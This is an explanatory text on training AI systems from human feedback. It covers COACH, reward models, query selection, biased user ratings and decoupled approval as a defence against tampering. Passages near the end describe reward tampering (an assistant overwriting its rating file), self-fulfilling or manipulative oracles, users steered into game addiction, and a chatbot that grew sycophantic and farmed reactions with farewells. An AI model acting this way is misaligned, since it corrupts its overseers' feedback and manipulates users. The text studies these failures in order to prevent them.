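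TAMER also forgot behaviors it had learned, and MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case that shows why. They used many rapid rewards, which added up to a large number, to teach the robot to stay still in front of the ball, and they taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove off. This can happen if, for example, the model predicts 5 for staying and 3 for driving. A single reward of +1 for staying is then 4 less than predicted, and with a step size of 0.6 the prediction for staying falls to 2.6, below the one for driving. In COACH, by contrast, any positive rating makes the rated action more likely.

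These trials are a demonstration rather than a measurement, because the only trainer knew how COACH worked and deliberately used the strategies it was designed for.

### Deep COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to a neural network that learns from images of the video game Minecraft. Deep COACH stores each rating with up to ten preceding steps and reuses the stored steps for many updates. Importance weights are meant to correct for changes in the policy since the agent took those steps. With fewer than 100 ratings and 10 to 15 minutes of training, two of the researchers taught the agent to walk to a gold block and, in a separate task, to patrol a room clockwise along its walls.

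Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but on patrol it stopped frequently and in some trials permanently forgot the task. The original COACH failed to learn either task reliably. It sometimes got stuck repeating one action regardless of feedback.

Deep COACH always takes the most probable action, because people find it hard to judge an agent that mixes actions at random. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the theory requires random sampling. In the two-action example, if B has a probability of 0.6, the agent takes B every time. With ratings of 1 for A and 0 for B, it receives only zeros and its policy never changes. If the rater adds 10 to both ratings, each rating of B raises its log-odds by 10 × 0.4 = 4, which trains the agent towards the worse action. The policy moves the right way only if B gets a negative rating, such as its advantage of −0.4. Whether people really rate by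 advantage is therefore very important when the agent doesn't sample.

Deep COACH reduces the risk with an *entropy bonus*, an extra term in the update that keeps the probabilities close to equal, so that a few ratings can change which action is most probable. Its trainers also gave many negative ratings. These made up the vast majority of their feedback early in the block task, whereas trainers in earlier experiments were generous.

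The trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, which Arumugam and colleagues interpret as a sign of policy-dependent feedback. But tired trainers would also give less, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out about similar declines in earlier studies. The two trainers had also helped to design the algorithm.

### Ratings as messages

The dog study shows that ratings depend on the learner's habits, but not that they equal the advantage. A dog that takes the same detour for the third time is doing what it usually does, so the advantage of its first step is 0. Participants gave that step −18.3 on average, clearly below zero. If ratings equalled the advantage, the good dog that got worse would also have received the harshest ratings, but the mean for that group was −10.8. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The negative rating for repeating the detour is harder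 to explain, unless people also compare the dog with the behaviour they want, or punish it to tell it to try something else.

Psychologists have evidence that people use rewards and punishments to send such messages. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Mark Ho and colleagues compared two models of teachers. In one, the teacher expects the learner to try to maximize its rewards. In the other, the teacher expects the learner to interpret feedback as a comment on its action. Participants trained virtual animals, rating isolated actions in one experiment and a learner that changed over time in another. Both experiments supported the second model. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues concluded that people use rewards and punishments to communicate with learners rather than to reinforce their behavior.

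These results support treating each rating as a verdict on a single action instead of adding ratings up. They don't show that the verdict is an advantage, since a person who says "wrong" could be comparing the action with a fixed target just as easily as with the learner's usual behaviour.

If ratings are messages, their size may not show how much the policy should change. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same thing. COACH, however, multiplies its update by the size of the rating. A trainer who gives −50 out of frustration with a small, recurring mistake will therefore change the policy five times as much as one who calmly gives −10 to a serious mistake of the same probability.

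People also differ in how they give feedback. According to the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues, some trainers reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, others mainly punish, and some hardly respond. Experience with training pets influences which strategy they use. Instructions can also change what trainers mean by silence. In one experiment, researchers told trainers that the agent would take silence as approval or as disapproval, and the agent performed well only if it interpreted silence the way the trainers had been told it would.

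A policy gradient with sampled actions can handle some of this variation. In the two-action example, a trainer who only rewards gives A and B ratings of 1 and 0, and one who only punishes gives 0 and −1. The difference is 1 in both cases, so the expected update is the same. If an agent always takes its top-ranked action and starts with B, it learns only from the trainer who punishes. The trainer who only rewards gives B a 0, and neither TAMER nor Deep COACH learns from a rating of 0.

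## Ratings as data for a reward model, and the choice of what to rate

A rating can also be treated as evidence of what the rater prefers. This view assumes that people have fairly stable preferences and that each rating is a noisy, expensive sample of them. A program fits a reward model to the ratings, and the agent trains on the model's predictions instead of the ratings.

A reward model lets a small number of human answers train a policy on many more replies. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that collects raters' choices between two replies in batches of 64. After each batch, it updates the policy on 512 ordered pairs of replies that the reward model has scored. Half of these pairs come from a new batch of prompts, for which the update needs no answers from raters. A reward model also averages over people, so one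 careless answer has little effect if hundreds of others concern similar replies. But the policy also trains on the reward model's errors, and where those errors lie depends on which behaviour people rated.

The dog-training study in the previous section is evidence that ratings are not stable, but asking raters to compare two replies avoids part of this problem. A rater who has become stricter thinks less of both replies but may still prefer the same one.

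### From answers to rewards

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each reply has a reward r and that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

In the two-action example, A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, so raters choose A with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. Conversely, if 73 of 100 raters choose A, the estimated gap between their rewards is log(73/27), or about 0.99.

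With many different replies, the reward model is a neural network, and training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Each training step raises the predicted reward of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected reply, so surprising answers change the model more. For example, if the model predicts a reward for A that is 1 higher than for B, it gives A a probability of 0.73 and B a probability of 0.27, so the step is 2.7 times as large when the rater chooses B as when the rater chooses A. For robots, raters usually compare two short clips of behaviour, and r becomes the sum of the predicted rewards in each clip.

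Only differences between rewards appear in the formula, so comparisons can't show whether both replies are good or both are bad. The policy gradient doesn't require this information, because a constant added to all rewards in one state acts as a baseline.

For a thumbs up or down on a single reply, the usual choice is the logistic model:

P(thumbs up) = σ(r(a))

For a reply with reward r, the loss is −log σ(r) after a thumbs up and −log(1 − σ(r)) after a thumbs down. With this loss, a reward of 0 means that half of raters approve. But a rater's strictness no longer cancels out. If people who ask about tax law are harsher than people who ask for poems, the model gives lower rewards to replies about tax law, even if they are just as good.

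Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It defines the reward of reply y to prompt x as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where β is a small positive constant and π_ref is a fixed reference policy, usually the policy before DPO training. Several of the experiments below use DPO.

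### Which comparisons are informative

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive how much a comparison contributes to an estimate of the rewards. For a model with one parameter, the contribution is

p(1 − p) × (difference between the gradients of the two rewards)²

where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first reply. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a tie, 0.20 for a reward gap of 1 and 0.018 for a gap of 4, where the answer is almost certain in advance. This is a reason to ask about close calls, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds its query rule on it.

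The other factor rules out some near-ties. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the user asks whether a comment is positive or negative. A choice between the replies "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would be a near-tie, but the model would learn almost nothing from it because the replies mean the same thing. A choice between "positive" and "Neutral" would be informative.

A reward model can also predict 0.5 for two different reasons. Asghari and colleagues attach 100 small networks to their reward model, each with its own random starting point. If all 100 predict 0.5 for a pair, the model has learned that raters are split. If half predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the model hasn't yet learned what raters prefer, and a rater's answer would help. The variance of the predictions is 0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, but the average is 0.5 in both, so a rule that uses only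 the average treats the two pairs alike.

### Query-policy misalignment

Robotics researchers had tried for years to pick the most informative clips, but the results were often barely better than with random clips. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to where the clips come from. The algorithms store everything the agent has done in a *replay buffer* and pick clips from all of it, so many clips show behaviour that the agent has long since abandoned.

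To demonstrate this, they used PEBBLE, a popular algorithm, to train an agent to move across a square towards a goal. They chose clips from the buffer either uniformly at random or by how much several reward models disagreed about them. With both rules, the chosen clips typically lay outside the region that the current policy visited. The answers about these clips may have improved the reward model as a whole, but they hardly helped the policy.

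An error in the reward model has little effect on the expected policy gradient update for an action the policy rarely takes. If the model's reward for one action is wrong by δ, the expected update to that action's own parameter is wrong by p(1 − p)δ, where p is the action's probability. That is 0.25δ for an action with probability 0.5, but only about 0.001δ for one with probability 0.001.

Hu and colleagues changed the rule so that it draws clips at random from only the most recent trajectories, ten of them in most tasks. They also drew half of the experience used to update the agent's value estimates from these trajectories, and cut each labelled clip into many shorter ones. All methods received the same number of labels in each task. The new method clearly beat PEBBLE and a more elaborate successor on six simulated walking and running tasks, and did better on three tasks with a robot arm.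 It needed only one reward model, whereas the other two used three to measure disagreement.

When the researchers added the changes one at a time, the new query rule helped by itself, but the large gains also required the change to the value estimates. The rater was a script that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

Under this formula, if the action with probability 0.001 is the best one, a system that queries only recent behaviour will rarely detect it. Hu and colleagues tested a wider search by drawing 20 or 50 percent of the queries from the whole replay buffer, and performance fell. But the buffer contains only what the agent has already done, so this result doesn't show that querying new kinds of behaviour wouldn't help.

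This kind of misalignment doesn't arise if the system generates new behaviour from the current policy for every query, as online training of language models usually does. For chatbots, the remaining question is whether to use the current policy's replies without selection, choose among them, or mix in replies from another policy.

### Mixing two policies

Feng and colleagues argue that plain sampling from the current policy is slightly wrong for DPO. With true rewards, the policy gradient would correct each pair in proportion to the error in the model's reward gap. The DPO update is instead proportional to σ(true gap) − σ(model's gap), and the sigmoid σ flattens as gaps grow. Its slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.105 at a gap of 2, so the same error has less than half the effect on a pair that the model rates 2 apart.

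Their method, PILAF, compensates by asking about such pairs more often. It uses two variants of the current policy π:

π⁺(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) exp(r(x,y))

π⁻(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) exp(−r(x,y))

Here r is the DPO reward. Half of the time, both replies come from π. Otherwise, one comes from π⁺, which exaggerates the changes since the reference policy, and the other from π⁻, which partly undoes them. In the exact version of the method, a pair whose rewards differ by 2 gets 2.4 times the weight, relative to a pair with equal rewards, that it has under the current policy. This factor is 0.25/0.105, the slope of σ at 0 divided by its slope at 2, so it cancels the slope of σ. The practical version applies the formulas token by token and leaves out the normalizing constants. The software treats the sampled pairs as fixed when it computes the update, although their probabilities depend on the parameters it is adjusting.

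In the two-action example, suppose training has lowered B's probability from 0.5 to 0.1. With β = 0.1, π⁺ gives B a probability of 0.08 and π⁻ gives it 0.12. The difference is small for a single choice, but it accumulates over the tokens of a long reply.

PILAF and the close-call rule favor opposite kinds of pairs. Asking about near-ties makes the estimated rewards more precise, while PILAF gives extra weight to pairs that the model already rates far apart, so that the update points in the right direction. Feng and colleagues prove this result about the update's direction only up to a second-order error. They also prove that PILAF's comparisons reduce statistical error where it matters most for the policy.

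They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 161,000 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using another company's reward model in place of human raters. In the iterative setting, the system collects one comparison for every prompt and then trains on all of them. In the online setting, it collects new comparisons before every update. The objective is the average reward minus 0.1 times the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference.

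| Query rule | Source of the two replies | Generation cost per pair | Objective, iterative | Objective, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Both from the current policy | 2 | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 | Current policy, ranked by DPO reward | 8 | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | One from the current policy, one from the reference | 2 | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | Current policy, or π⁺ and π⁻ | 3 | −12.30 | −6.42 |

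In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with over 40 percent fewer labels. In the online setting, its reward was about the same as with plain sampling (−4.88 against −4.96), and most of its advantage came from staying closer to the reference (a divergence of 15.4 against 21.5). The hybrid rule came second in one setting and last in the other, so adding replies from an older policy isn't reliably useful.

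### Picking the most uncertain pair

Asghari and colleagues ask only about the current policy's replies but choose among them. For each prompt, the system draws 16 replies and asks about the pair

argmax over (y, y′) of Var_z [ P_z(y preferred to y′) ]

where z runs over the 100 small networks. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in this way. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a conventional system that had used 200,000, a gain of more than tenfold.

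Only part of this gain comes from the choice of pairs. The conventional system compared replies from the initial policy only. A third system compared two replies chosen at random from 16 that the current policy generated. It also beat the conventional system, but did less well than the one that picked the most uncertain pair. The abstract also mentions a 1,000-fold gain at one million labels, but this is extrapolated from a fitted curve, since the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts.

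Both of the newer systems also add a small positive constant to every training signal. Without it, performance collapsed after a while. By the baseline argument, the constant would have no effect on average if all replies came straight from the policy. It can have an effect here because the system selects many of the replies it trains on, such as the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a more elaborate rule for choosing which pairs of replies to label gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random choice with the same number of labels. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, on 10,000 examples per task. The random rule drew pairs from the current policy's replies. The elaborate rule first picked the prompts on which the policy was least predictable, then the pairs with the largest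 gap in DPO reward, and took about 20 times as long per cycle.

The elaborate rule did help when training was unstable. With one of the judges, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks under random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, but lost nothing under the elaborate rule. The stronger models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, showed much smaller differences.

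The rule that Oh and colleagues tested is an odd example of uncertainty sampling, because it picks pairs with a large reward gap, where the model is confident about the answer. They credit their approach partly to a 2024 paper by Muldrew and colleagues, but *CoAct* (2026) credits the same paper with a rule that picks the pairs with the *lowest* certainty. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about rules that pick close calls or pairs on which networks disagree. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one variant, and suggest that random pairs from a capable model are already varied enough to learn from.

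Both groups drew all their candidates from the current policy, so neither experiment shows what happens when the best reply is one the policy almost never writes. Zhang (2026) addresses this problem in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, arguing that exploration bonuses based on averages under the current policy can be unreliable, so that training abandons rarely judged replies too early. The proposed method uses past comparisons to identify replies with high uncertainty and gives them a bonus. Zhang reports better results than strong alternatives with the same amount of data.

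### A policy gradient straight from comparisons

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, use comparisons without fitting any reward model. Their queries compare the current policy with a slightly altered copy of itself. Each update takes five steps:

1. Pick a random direction v in parameter space, and move the parameters a small distance μ along it.
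2. Let the current and the altered policy act, and collect N pairs of trajectories, one from each.
3. Ask M people about each pair, and compute the share p that prefers the altered policy's trajectory. Keep p a little away from 0 and 1.
4. Turn each share into a reward gap by inverting σ, which gives log(p/(1 − p)), and average the gaps.
5. Move the parameters in the direction (d/μ) × average gap × v, where d is the number of parameters.

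The parameters move towards the altered policy if it does better and away from it if it does worse. In the two-action example with μ = 0.4, the altered policy chooses B with probability 0.599 instead of 0.5. The expected rating changes by −0.0987, and dividing this by μ estimates the gradient as −0.247. The exact gradient is −0.25.

The estimate needs many raters per pair. Suppose the altered policy takes A and the current one takes B. If a large panel prefers A by 73 to 27 percent, step 4 recovers the true gap of 1. With a single rater, the share preferring A is either 0 or 1. If step 3 trims it to 0.27 or 0.73, the estimated gap is −1 or +1 and averages only 0.46 across raters.

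Zhang and Ying prove that the method converges to a point where the gradient is near zero, which may not be the best policy. Their upper bound on the number of answers grows with the eighth power of d, the number of parameters, so doubling d multiplies the bound by 256.

The first test used a grid of 25 cells in which each move had a 40 percent chance of going the wrong way. The policy had 100 parameters. Between updates, 1,000 simulated raters judged each of 1,000 pairs, giving one million answers. The method's final policy had an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a reward model with a standard algorithm and 1.71 for online DPO, each plus or minus 0.09. DPO with a fixed set of comparisons reached only −4.13, partly because its derivation assumes that actions have predictable results. In a second test, with a much smaller panel of different simulated raters, the method again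 did best, but its performance fluctuated more during training.

### Who answers

Unlike in the cases so far, most users of a deployed product rate nothing, and those who rate are not a random sample. Suppose a like counts as +1, a dislike as −1 and silence as 0, and 1,000 people see each of two replies. The first reply gets ratings from 200 people, 60 percent of whom like it. The second gets ratings from only 50, but 80 percent of them like it.

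| | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 120 | 40 |
| Dislikes | 80 | 10 |
| Score if silence counts as 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Weight per rating | 5 | 20 |
| Reweighted score | 0.20 | 0.60 |

When a missing rating counts as 0, the first reply gets the higher average reward because more people rate it. The correction divides each rating by the probability that a viewer rates that reply, which multiplies ratings by 5 for the first reply and by 20 for the second. If a policy picks each reply half the time, the expected update to the log-odds of the second is −0.0025 without these weights and +0.1 with them.

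Recommender-system researchers call this method inverse propensity scoring. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) notes that it is unbiased if the probabilities are right, but that estimating them correctly is almost impossible. Large weights also make the result noisy. One extra dislike of the second reply lowers its reweighted score by 0.02, four times as much as an extra dislike of the first reply lowers that reply's score.

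The correction also assumes that the people who rate a reply are typical of those who see it. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) notes that dissatisfied users rate more often. Suppose 80 percent of viewers are satisfied, and 2 percent of them rate the reply, compared with 10 percent of the dissatisfied. Then 56 percent of the ratings are negative. Dividing by the overall response rate gives a score of −0.11, while the true score is +0.60.

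The paper's partial remedy is to group conversations by topic and weight each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of the ratings. If coding questions make up half of the conversations but 80 percent of the ratings, and raters like 50 percent of coding replies and 90 percent of the others, the raw approval rate is 58 percent and the reweighted one is 70 percent. The simple form of this method removes the bias only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to respond. A more elaborate version of the model relaxes that assumption with separate parameters for each topic.

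Some signals contain no dislikes. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers one such signal, whether a user copies a reply. Its model assumes that users copy a reply only if they like it and are also inclined to copy things in that situation. It estimates a probability for each condition and uses both to infer whether a user liked a reply they didn't copy. Suppose a user likes a reply with probability 0.8. If users copy 25 percent of the replies they like, there is still a 75 percent chance that the user liked a reply they didn't copy. If they copy 90 percent, the chance is 29 percent.

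Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. But the share of users who copy a reply is the product of the share who like it and the share of those who then copy it. A copying rate of 20 percent could mean that 80 percent like the reply and a quarter of those copy it, or that 40 percent like it and half of those copy it. Telling these cases apart requires information beyond the copying data. The experiments artificially hid some of the ratings in datasets of explicit ratings, so they don't show how well the separation works for real users.

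### Training on live reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of training a Meta chatbot on users' reactions. Users of Meta AI can attach a heart to a reply, and they do so for about 0.1 percent of replies. The team labelled replies with a heart 1 and all others 0, then trained a logistic reward model on a million examples, 10 percent of which had hearts. Because the lack of a reaction counted as a 0, the model learned to predict how often people react as well as how much they like a reply.

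The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. It weighted hearts at 0.1 in one version, at 0.3 in another, and not at all in a baseline. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the smaller weight and by 28 percent with the larger one. The 95 percent interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7 to 18.7 percent. It is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may send many.

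Average helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 percent in the two versions. The reward model also penalized justified refusals, which users rarely reward with a heart. The chatbot became more effusive, a change related to sycophancy. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user had written gibberish. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent in the baseline to 2.0 and 2.8 percent. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

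Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. As with the first reply in the table above, but on a large scale, a farewell collects more reactions whether or not it is a better reply. Dividing by the probability of a reaction might have reduced the effect, but Meta had no record of how many satisfied users left no reaction. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a heart only when the reply also scores well on helpfulness.

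The model's predictions were accurate across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the change in hearts in live tests. However, none of those versions had been trained to collect hearts, and a model that predicts reactions to ordinary replies well can still be an unsafe target for training. Cursor's code suggestions avoid the ambiguity of a missing reaction, because the editor records whether the user accepts or rejects each suggestion it shows.

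### What would settle where queries should come from

The experiments on query rules all used simulated raters. Those used by Asghari and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the reward model's assumption about people is true by construction. Real people may answer close calls more erratically, or by habits such as preferring the longer reply, which would make close calls less useful than the formula predicts.

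The studies also tend to change several things at once. Hu and colleagues changed the value estimates along with the queries, and the tenfold gain at Google DeepMind includes the benefit of moving from the initial policy to the current one. A better test would keep the reward model and the policy update the same and collect the same number of answers from real people under each sampling rule: random pairs from the current policy, the most uncertain of those pairs, and pairs from a mixture of policies.

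Researchers could then measure the reward model's error twice, on replies from the policy that generated the queries and on replies from the policy many updates later. If random pairs from the current policy did as well as the alternatives on both sets of replies, there would be little reason to use a more elaborate method. If they did well only on the earlier replies, the extra effort of exploration might be worthwhile. At least one task would need a good solution that the starting policy almost never produces, so that the test could show the effect of never having that solution rated. The final judgement should come from randomly selected users who are all asked for a rating, and researchers should record who declines.

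## Rating an action sampled separately from the action taken

An agent's action can change the rating that the system records for it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the example in the Alignment Newsletter of a personal assistant program that sometimes asks its user how satisfied they are, writes the answer to a file and trains on the file. If the program overwrites the file with top marks, a coupled system, which rates the action taken, uses those marks as the rating for overwriting the file.

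One remedy is to sample a second action from the policy, independently of the action taken, and ask the user to rate that one. Only the probability of the second action is then updated. Overwriting the file can still inflate the rating, but the inflated rating is assigned to the second action.

### Answers that nobody reads

A similar idea appeared earlier in designs for question-answering systems. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers *oracles*, AI systems that can only answer questions. An oracle rewarded for correct predictions can increase its reward by giving self-fulfilling answers. A very capable one might persuade people to give it more control.

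Their *counterfactual oracle* earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. With a small probability, an *erasure event* E occurs, and the system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise people read the answer and the reward is 0. The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't, F is the quantity in question and o is the answer. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², whose average is highest when o is the expected value of F. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. In the cases that count, the answer has no influence on F.

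Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction is public, the company earns 70 percent of what it would have earned without it, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, although the company earns 7.8 if people read that prediction. An oracle trained on public predictions could instead settle on 10.5, which is correct only because publishing it raises the company's profit to that figure (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

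The design fails if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle's best answer then depends on how people react to the second oracle's answer. Later work varied the design. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents it as a diagram with two copies of the world, in which the reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures occur only in the model the system uses for planning.

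### Why some assumption about corruption is necessary

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed rewards may be wrong. In its model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a *corruption function* turns that reward into the one the agent observes. In one example, a household robot observes the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor.

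They proved that no learning method can guarantee good results if rewards can be corrupted in every possible way. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Either both observations are right, or the true rewards are the other way round and the corruption swaps them. The robot gets the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a fraction f of its time in the shower, it earns f per step in the first world and 1 − f in the second. In at least one of them it earns no more than 0.5 per step, when it could have earned 1.

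The general proof works the same way. For every pair of a true reward function R and a corruption function, another pair with true reward 1 − R produces identical observations. Everitt and colleagues measure a policy by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward function. If every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

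Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem for ordinary reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases with only two corrupt states in which even an agent that reasons about possible corruption can end up in a state with the lowest true reward. An ordinary agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other observation that could contradict an inflated reward.

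The situation improves if the agent can learn about a state's reward while in a different state, for example if the robot asks someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* reinforcement learning. Consider two states with rewards of 0 or 1, at most one of which corrupts what the agent observes there. If the agent gets the report "0 for the first state, 1 for the second" in both states, the report must be true, because at least one state is reliable. An ordinary agent observes each state's reward only from within that state. If it observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second, it can rule out only one of the four possible pairs of true rewards.

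More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of every state that it can observe either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, in which case a majority vote gives the right answer. Without a limit on q, the impossibility result applies again, because the agent can't distinguish correct reports from reports that are wrong in the same way everywhere.

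For agents without such reports, Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards. The average regret is then at most about 0.06 per step if at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can stay in any state.

### Corrupt feedback as a decision process

Uesato and colleagues also use decoupled feedback, but the query concerns another action in the current state instead of another state. The ratings therefore concern situations that the agent actually gets into. They use a model from Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, called a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the formal name for the arrangement of states, actions and rewards in the first section.) Each step goes as follows:

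1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and submits a query k.
2. The human's true feedback on the query is d = δ(s,k).
3. The action changes the state to s′.
4. The agent receives c(s′,k,d), where c is the corruption function.

The action taken can affect the recorded feedback only through the new state s′, which includes everything relevant in the world, such as the rater's state of mind and the contents of the file.

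The model also contains a true reward function, which defines the task and is used only to evaluate the agent. The agent's designers choose the feedback function δ, which can supply a rating of the taken action, a rating of a hypothetical action, or a demonstration of what to do.

Kumar and colleagues apply the model to a personal assistant. The true reward is the user's satisfaction according to the preferences they would have without any manipulation, and corruption is the difference between those preferences and the ones they report. For example, the assistant might get its user hooked on games, because the user's preferences would then be easier to predict and satisfy.

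Uesato and colleagues use approval as the feedback. Because the agent doesn't carry out the queried action, later ratings don't reflect its consequences, so the rater has to account for them when rating the action. The discount factor is therefore 0, and the proofs assume that the rater can judge long-term consequences accurately.

Everitt's impossibility result means that they also have to restrict the corruption. They assume that it adds the same amount to the rating of every query:

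c(s′,k,d) = d + c_s′

The amount c_s′ can depend on the taken action, through the new state, but not on the query, as when an agent presses a button to add 10 points to its score. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, where an action might, for example, inflate only the ratings of queries about that action.

### The decoupled policy gradient

Their first algorithm, decoupled approval policy gradients, repeats these steps:

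1. Observe the state s.
2. Draw an action a from the policy and carry it out.
3. Draw a query k from the same policy, independently of a.
4. Observe the new state s′ and receive the recorded rating d̃ = δ(s,k) + c_s′.
5. Change the parameters by α × d̃ × ∇ log π(k|s).

Setting k = a in step 3 would give the ordinary policy gradient. With independent draws, the average update, leaving out the learning rate α, is

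E[(δ(s,k) + c_s′) ∇ log π(k|s)]

= E[δ(s,k) ∇ log π(k|s)] + E[c_s′ ∇ log π(k|s)]

= E[δ(s,k) ∇ log π(k|s)] + E[c_s′] × E[∇ log π(k|s)]

= E[δ(s,k) ∇ log π(k|s)]

The third line splits the average of a product into a product of averages, which is valid because c_s′ depends on the action a and not on the query k, and a and k are independent given the state. The last line follows because the score function averages to zero. Only the gradient of the expected true rating remains, and the corruption acts as a random baseline.

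With coupled sampling, c_s′ depends on the rated action, so the third line would be false. The update then follows the gradient of the true rating plus the corruption, and a large enough corruption can outweigh a low true rating for tampering. Suppose a tampering action succeeds in 20 percent of attempts and deserves a rating 1 point lower than the best action, which never causes corruption. Tampering then earns a higher average recorded rating if success adds more than 1/0.2 = 5 points.

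The rater doesn't have to recognize tampering for the decoupled algorithm to work. As Shah points out, a user who is asked whether the assistant should overwrite the file only has to notice that this wouldn't help them, not that it would corrupt the training data. But their answer must be correct when the assistant asks about the action without taking it, so the method relies on people not favouring tampering from the start.

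Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update never lowers the expected true rating when a single parameter sets the mixture of two fixed policies, as in the two-action example. For a neural network, the average update is still the uncorrupted gradient, but training may stop at a local optimum, as with any policy gradient.

### Tampering in the two-action example

Suppose again that action A deserves a rating of 1 and action B a rating of 0, and that both have probability 0.5. Taking B now adds 10 to whatever rating the system records. With a learning rate of 1, the possible updates to the log-odds of B are:

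| Taken action | Query | Recorded rating | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | −0.5 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 11 | −5.5 |
| B | B | 10 | +5.0 |

Under coupled sampling, only the first and last rows can occur, each with probability 0.5. The average update is therefore +2.25, towards tampering, and one update of that size would raise the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.90. Under decoupled sampling, each row has probability 0.25. The average update is −0.25, the same as without tampering, and would lower the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.44. For any probability p of B, the average update is +9p(1 − p) under coupled sampling and −p(1 − p) under decoupled sampling.

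The corruption still adds noise. It raises the standard deviation of a single decoupled update from 0.25 to about 3.7, and averaging that back down to 0.25 would take 221 ratings. With a learning rate of 1, a single draw from the last row makes B almost certain, so training needs a much smaller rate.

Subtracting the mean recorded rating of 5.5 lowers the standard deviation only to 2.5, because the corruption varies with the taken action. But under decoupled sampling, the baseline may depend on the taken action, since that action is independent of the query. The mean recorded rating is 0.5 after A and 10.5 after B, and subtracting the mean for the action taken makes all four updates equal to −0.25. Under coupled sampling, this method would subtract each rating from itself, making every update zero.

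If the means are unknown, the system can make two independent queries after each taken action and subtract one rating from the other, as in the first section. Both ratings contain the same corruption, so it cancels. The average update stays at −0.25 and the standard deviation falls to 0.25, but each step requires a second rating.

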